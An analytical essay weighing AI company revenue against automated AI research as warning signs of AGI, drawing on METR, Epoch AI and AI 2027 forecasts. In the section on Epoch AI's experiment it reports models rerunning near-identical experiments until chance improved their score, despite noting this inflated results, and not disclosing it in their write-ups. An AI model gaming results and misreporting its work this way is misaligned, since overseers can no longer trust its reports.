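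They also argue that broad automation would be worth more than automated research. They estimate that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about a fifth of US growth in labour productivity since 1988, and businesses spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Barnett later restated the claim more precisely in an online discussion, saying that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labour broadly.

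Even if that is true, it doesn't determine which comes first. A company might automate its own research in 2027 and earn nearly all its money from other work in the 2030s. One reader of the essay argued for starting with research because every researcher paid to automate one narrow task could instead help build automated researchers, which could then automate a great many tasks. Erdil and Barnett note that firms generally capture little of the value of their R&D because much of it spills over to others. This is less of a deterrent for an AI company that uses its discoveries in its next model before its rivals learn of them.

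### Patel's change of mind

In 2025, Patel dismissed the idea of automated AI researchers because the models lacked a child's ability to learn. He explains why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He now thinks that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that by 2030 AI will at least match the best human experts in every field.

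Much of Patel's argument is about mathematics. An AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep questions or founding new fields. This limitation is serious for mathematicians, who mainly want to understand things, but less so for AI companies, which mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. They can make a lot of progress by testing one idea after another without much new theory.

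He gives the example of the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that somebody could have invented it two years earlier, since much of the groundwork already existed. If existing work has also laid the groundwork for other useful ideas, AI that can draw on the whole literature and work without tiring should be good at finding them.

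Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part of improving a score, which is defining one that the AI can't raise by cheating. She considers this "most of the game of making AGI". A researcher who wants a model to have better judgement, for example, has to turn that vague idea into something a computer can grade.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, lists measures that he thinks would work, including how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether an AI trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to work on tasks other than the one they were invented for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, but it also turned out to be good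 at generating images.

The first measure is a strong answer to Wu for the early stage of training, when the model is learning to predict text. The others are less convincing as a full answer. Training a new model on pre-1700 texts for every idea would be slow and expensive, and a model could become excellent at games and mathematics without learning to run a project. Patel himself observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. This supports Wu's worry that scores can fail to measure what matters. It also counts against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that broad automation will come first, because it shows how far ahead AI can get in work that a computer can check.

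*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from 27 November, featured Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of a software intelligence explosion within about three years at 10–20%, and both he and Patel said Kokotajlo's estimate was above 50%. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Even Erdil's 10–20% estimate leaves a substantial chance that AGI will arrive before revenue indicates that it is coming.

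### Who pays for the computing power

Automating research inside a company still costs money, so revenue also matters as a way to fund it. In *Comments on “AI 2027”*, Randaly suggested that if superhuman coding took until 2028 instead of 2027, a shortage of money could delay AGI until the mid-2030s or later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, doubted the delay would be that long. He thought that if AGI was close in 2027, revenue would be rising and investment would continue.

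Randaly disagreed, arguing that investors ultimately want profit and that OpenAI's investors probably didn't believe in AGI. They would therefore not fund ever larger research budgets just because AGI was getting closer. OpenAI's planned research budget for 2028 was $183 billion, more than the $155 billion that venture capital funds worldwide invested in business software in 2024.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that AI companies could reduce their losses by cutting research, and that if they all had to cut it at once, none would fall behind. This is a good reason to think the companies would survive, but Randaly answered that such cuts would still prove the scenario wrong.

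In the scenario, OpenBrain spends $100 billion on computing power in 2027, which its revenue of $140 billion covers. If revenue had stayed at the 2026 level of $45 billion, investors would have had to supply $55 billion for computing power alone. Low revenue could therefore delay AGI even if it is a poor guide to how close AGI is.

In April 2025, Randaly predicted that OpenAI would never again be able to raise as much money as it just had. By October, according to FutureSearch, the company had reached a valuation of $500 billion and made a $300 billion data centre deal with Oracle. Investors were evidently willing to pay for much more computing power than OpenAI's sales at the time could support.

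## What research speed and revenue have shown so far

Until 2026, outsiders could hardly test the research reply, because AI companies revealed little about how fast they were developing their models. Revenue was easier to follow, though mostly through press reports. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on AI's role in their research, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

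### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic supplied METR with data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

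METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress over the past year at about twice its earlier pace. Its main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, soon used METR's estimate in its own forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and that it credited AI with "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. They infer that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

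The result depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and not a lasting change in the trend. Adding the internal models gives an increase of about 1.9 times. This supports one part of the research reply, that a company's products can give outsiders an outdated picture of its progress.

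The public evidence for how much AI contributed to the speed-up is weaker. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR also concluded that no visible bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

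Progress can also speed up without AI doing any research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models probably explain little of METR's doubling, because the first ones came out in 2024 and METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. But another new method could have had a similar effect since then.

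### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). As in *AI 2027*, faster researchers directly speed up only the improvement of algorithms. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2). If they provided two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough.

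Researchers also need chips for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times as much. She then raises this to about 10, because several months of fast progress will have used up the easier improvements. With an uplift of 10, a researcher would do ten days of work in one day, which is worth more than having ten researchers who must coordinate.

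Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift at about 12, close to Cotra's figure, but such self-reports are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and thought it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers. METR's previous research had also shown that people find it hard to judge their own uplift. Still, the main finding could hold even if the staff are far off. If their true uplift is 6, half their estimate, algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast. Overall progress is then about 1.7 times as fast, assuming algorithms provide half of it.

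Experiments give lower figures, though they measure different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared only two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger.

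Another estimate uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. The new code may be less concise, because AI can easily write more code than a task needs.

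Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports the share of the company's research work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to over 26% in August. That is a large increase for six months, but it would not by itself double the pace of research. Even if the work Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of the speed-up needed for a doubling would have to come from work that people still lead with Claude's help.

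OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The paper announced in September that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

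### Epoch AI's test of independent research

AI that speeds up human researchers may still be unable to replace them. Epoch AI tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing this method and had no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to come up with ideas, test them and improve on a strong existing method.

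GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this and excluding gains that didn't count, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, even though both had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the result, and neither properly disclosed it in its write-up.

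Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it had probably memorized details of the paper and partly rebuilt the human method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild that method but gave up after several failed experiments. These models struggled to carry out a good idea even when someone else had already come up with it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

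These results are compatible with METR's. A researcher can choose the idea, notice a suspicious result and let AI do most of the work in between, whereas Epoch AI's models had to do everything. A company also has far more computing power than 3,000 chip-hours, and perhaps better models. The experiment is mainly evidence against the view that AI could already run a company's research by itself. It covers only one method, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

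### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI's rose from about $20 billion to about $25 billion by the spring. Even if OpenAI didn't grow after that, the two companies' combined annualized revenue had reached about $90 billion by the end of July. This is about 1/220 of the $20 trillion that knowledge workers earn a year, up from 1/1,000 when Patel made his argument.

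Revenue growth had also been speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing much faster than OpenAI, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's did. By July this no longer explained all of the acceleration, since sevenfold growth in seven months is well above Anthropic's earlier trend of about tenfold a year.

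A sceptic can accept these figures and still deny that AGI is near, because one very good product could produce them. If programmers earned $1 trillion of the $20 trillion, and AI did all their work at a tenth of the price, it would bring in $100 billion a year without being able to do any other job. Revenue would level off once most programmers had been using AI for a while.

Sceptics can also suspect a bubble, in which start-ups pay for AI with investors' money and stop when the money runs out. Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI, because open-source competition pushes them down. That suggests customers get good value, but it doesn't show how many could keep paying if investment stopped.

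### Revenue as a way to forecast AGI

Kokotajlo doubted in 2020 that economic growth would give much warning of powerful AI, but he and his colleagues now use company revenue as evidence about timelines. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue from $20 billion a year to $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, at a growth rate of 4.1 times a year. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4,750-fold in six years, just short of the 5,000-fold increase needed, so it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

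The date when AI revenue would reach $100 trillion depends heavily on the growth rate. It would be 2029 if revenue grew tenfold each year, and 2038 if it doubled each year. An industry that earned this much would have to be doing most of the world's work, so if growth continued, AGI could well come before that date.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead compared revenue with AI capability instead of with time in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They found that the leading company's revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index. They extrapolated from this to guess the company's revenue when it reached the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This method can account for a slowdown in data centre construction, or for AI speeding up research, because either would change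 how fast the index rises.

They trust the revenue method less than one based on coding uplift. Nobody knows how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, but the uplift it would bring is easier to estimate. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips serve customers. If a company moved chips from serving customers to research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, revenue could fall behind capability when the forecast mattered most.

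### The uplift model

The simplest version of their uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

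The starting value is hard to establish. An earlier METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, the forecasts are:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
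|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The staff surveys may be more useful for estimating the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected this to three and a half months because one of the models was unusually far above the long-term trend. Any exaggeration by employees would affect the doubling time only if the proportion by which they exaggerate had grown.

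Kokotajlo got similar dates from the revenue method, the uplift method and a method based on the length of tasks AI can complete, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The authors' overall medians for an Automated Coder were still far apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

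### The November revision

METR's report changed these forecasts within three months. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. He also gave a 50% chance that a later milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher able to replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

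Several simple methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Extrapolating AI's improving judgement about which experiments to run gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The group also selected the runs of its full model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and their median date was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later, because AI's contribution grew too quickly in many of the original runs.

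Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also warn that staff reports may be too optimistic, and they could not establish why their model had been wrong. This last problem weakens the February 2027 result in particular, because if the model missed the acceleration due to a mistaken assumption, the few runs that match it may be right for the wrong reasons. Most of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so they share much of their evidence.

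### Which came first

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario they had co-written. They estimated in February 2026 that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. AI's effect on research was behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By August they put the overall pace at 70–90%.

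This was the reverse of what the research reply would suggest. Customers were already paying more than the scenario had predicted, while AI was contributing less to research than predicted. This is only mild evidence against the reply, because the scenario also had revenue growing quickly from the start, and a $2 billion difference is small.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that, with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, research in November was five months ahead of the scenario, in which OpenBrain reaches this speed in about April 2027. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the speed-up may have started earlier. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

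Revenue did not fall behind the scenario's figures. If Anthropic's annualized revenue grew smoothly to $65 billion by the end of July and then stopped growing, the company would take in about $44 billion in 2026, close to the $45 billion that the scenario gives OpenBrain for that year. So research and revenue took off in the same year, and revenue growth gave some warning, although the level of revenue gave much less, as in the scenario.
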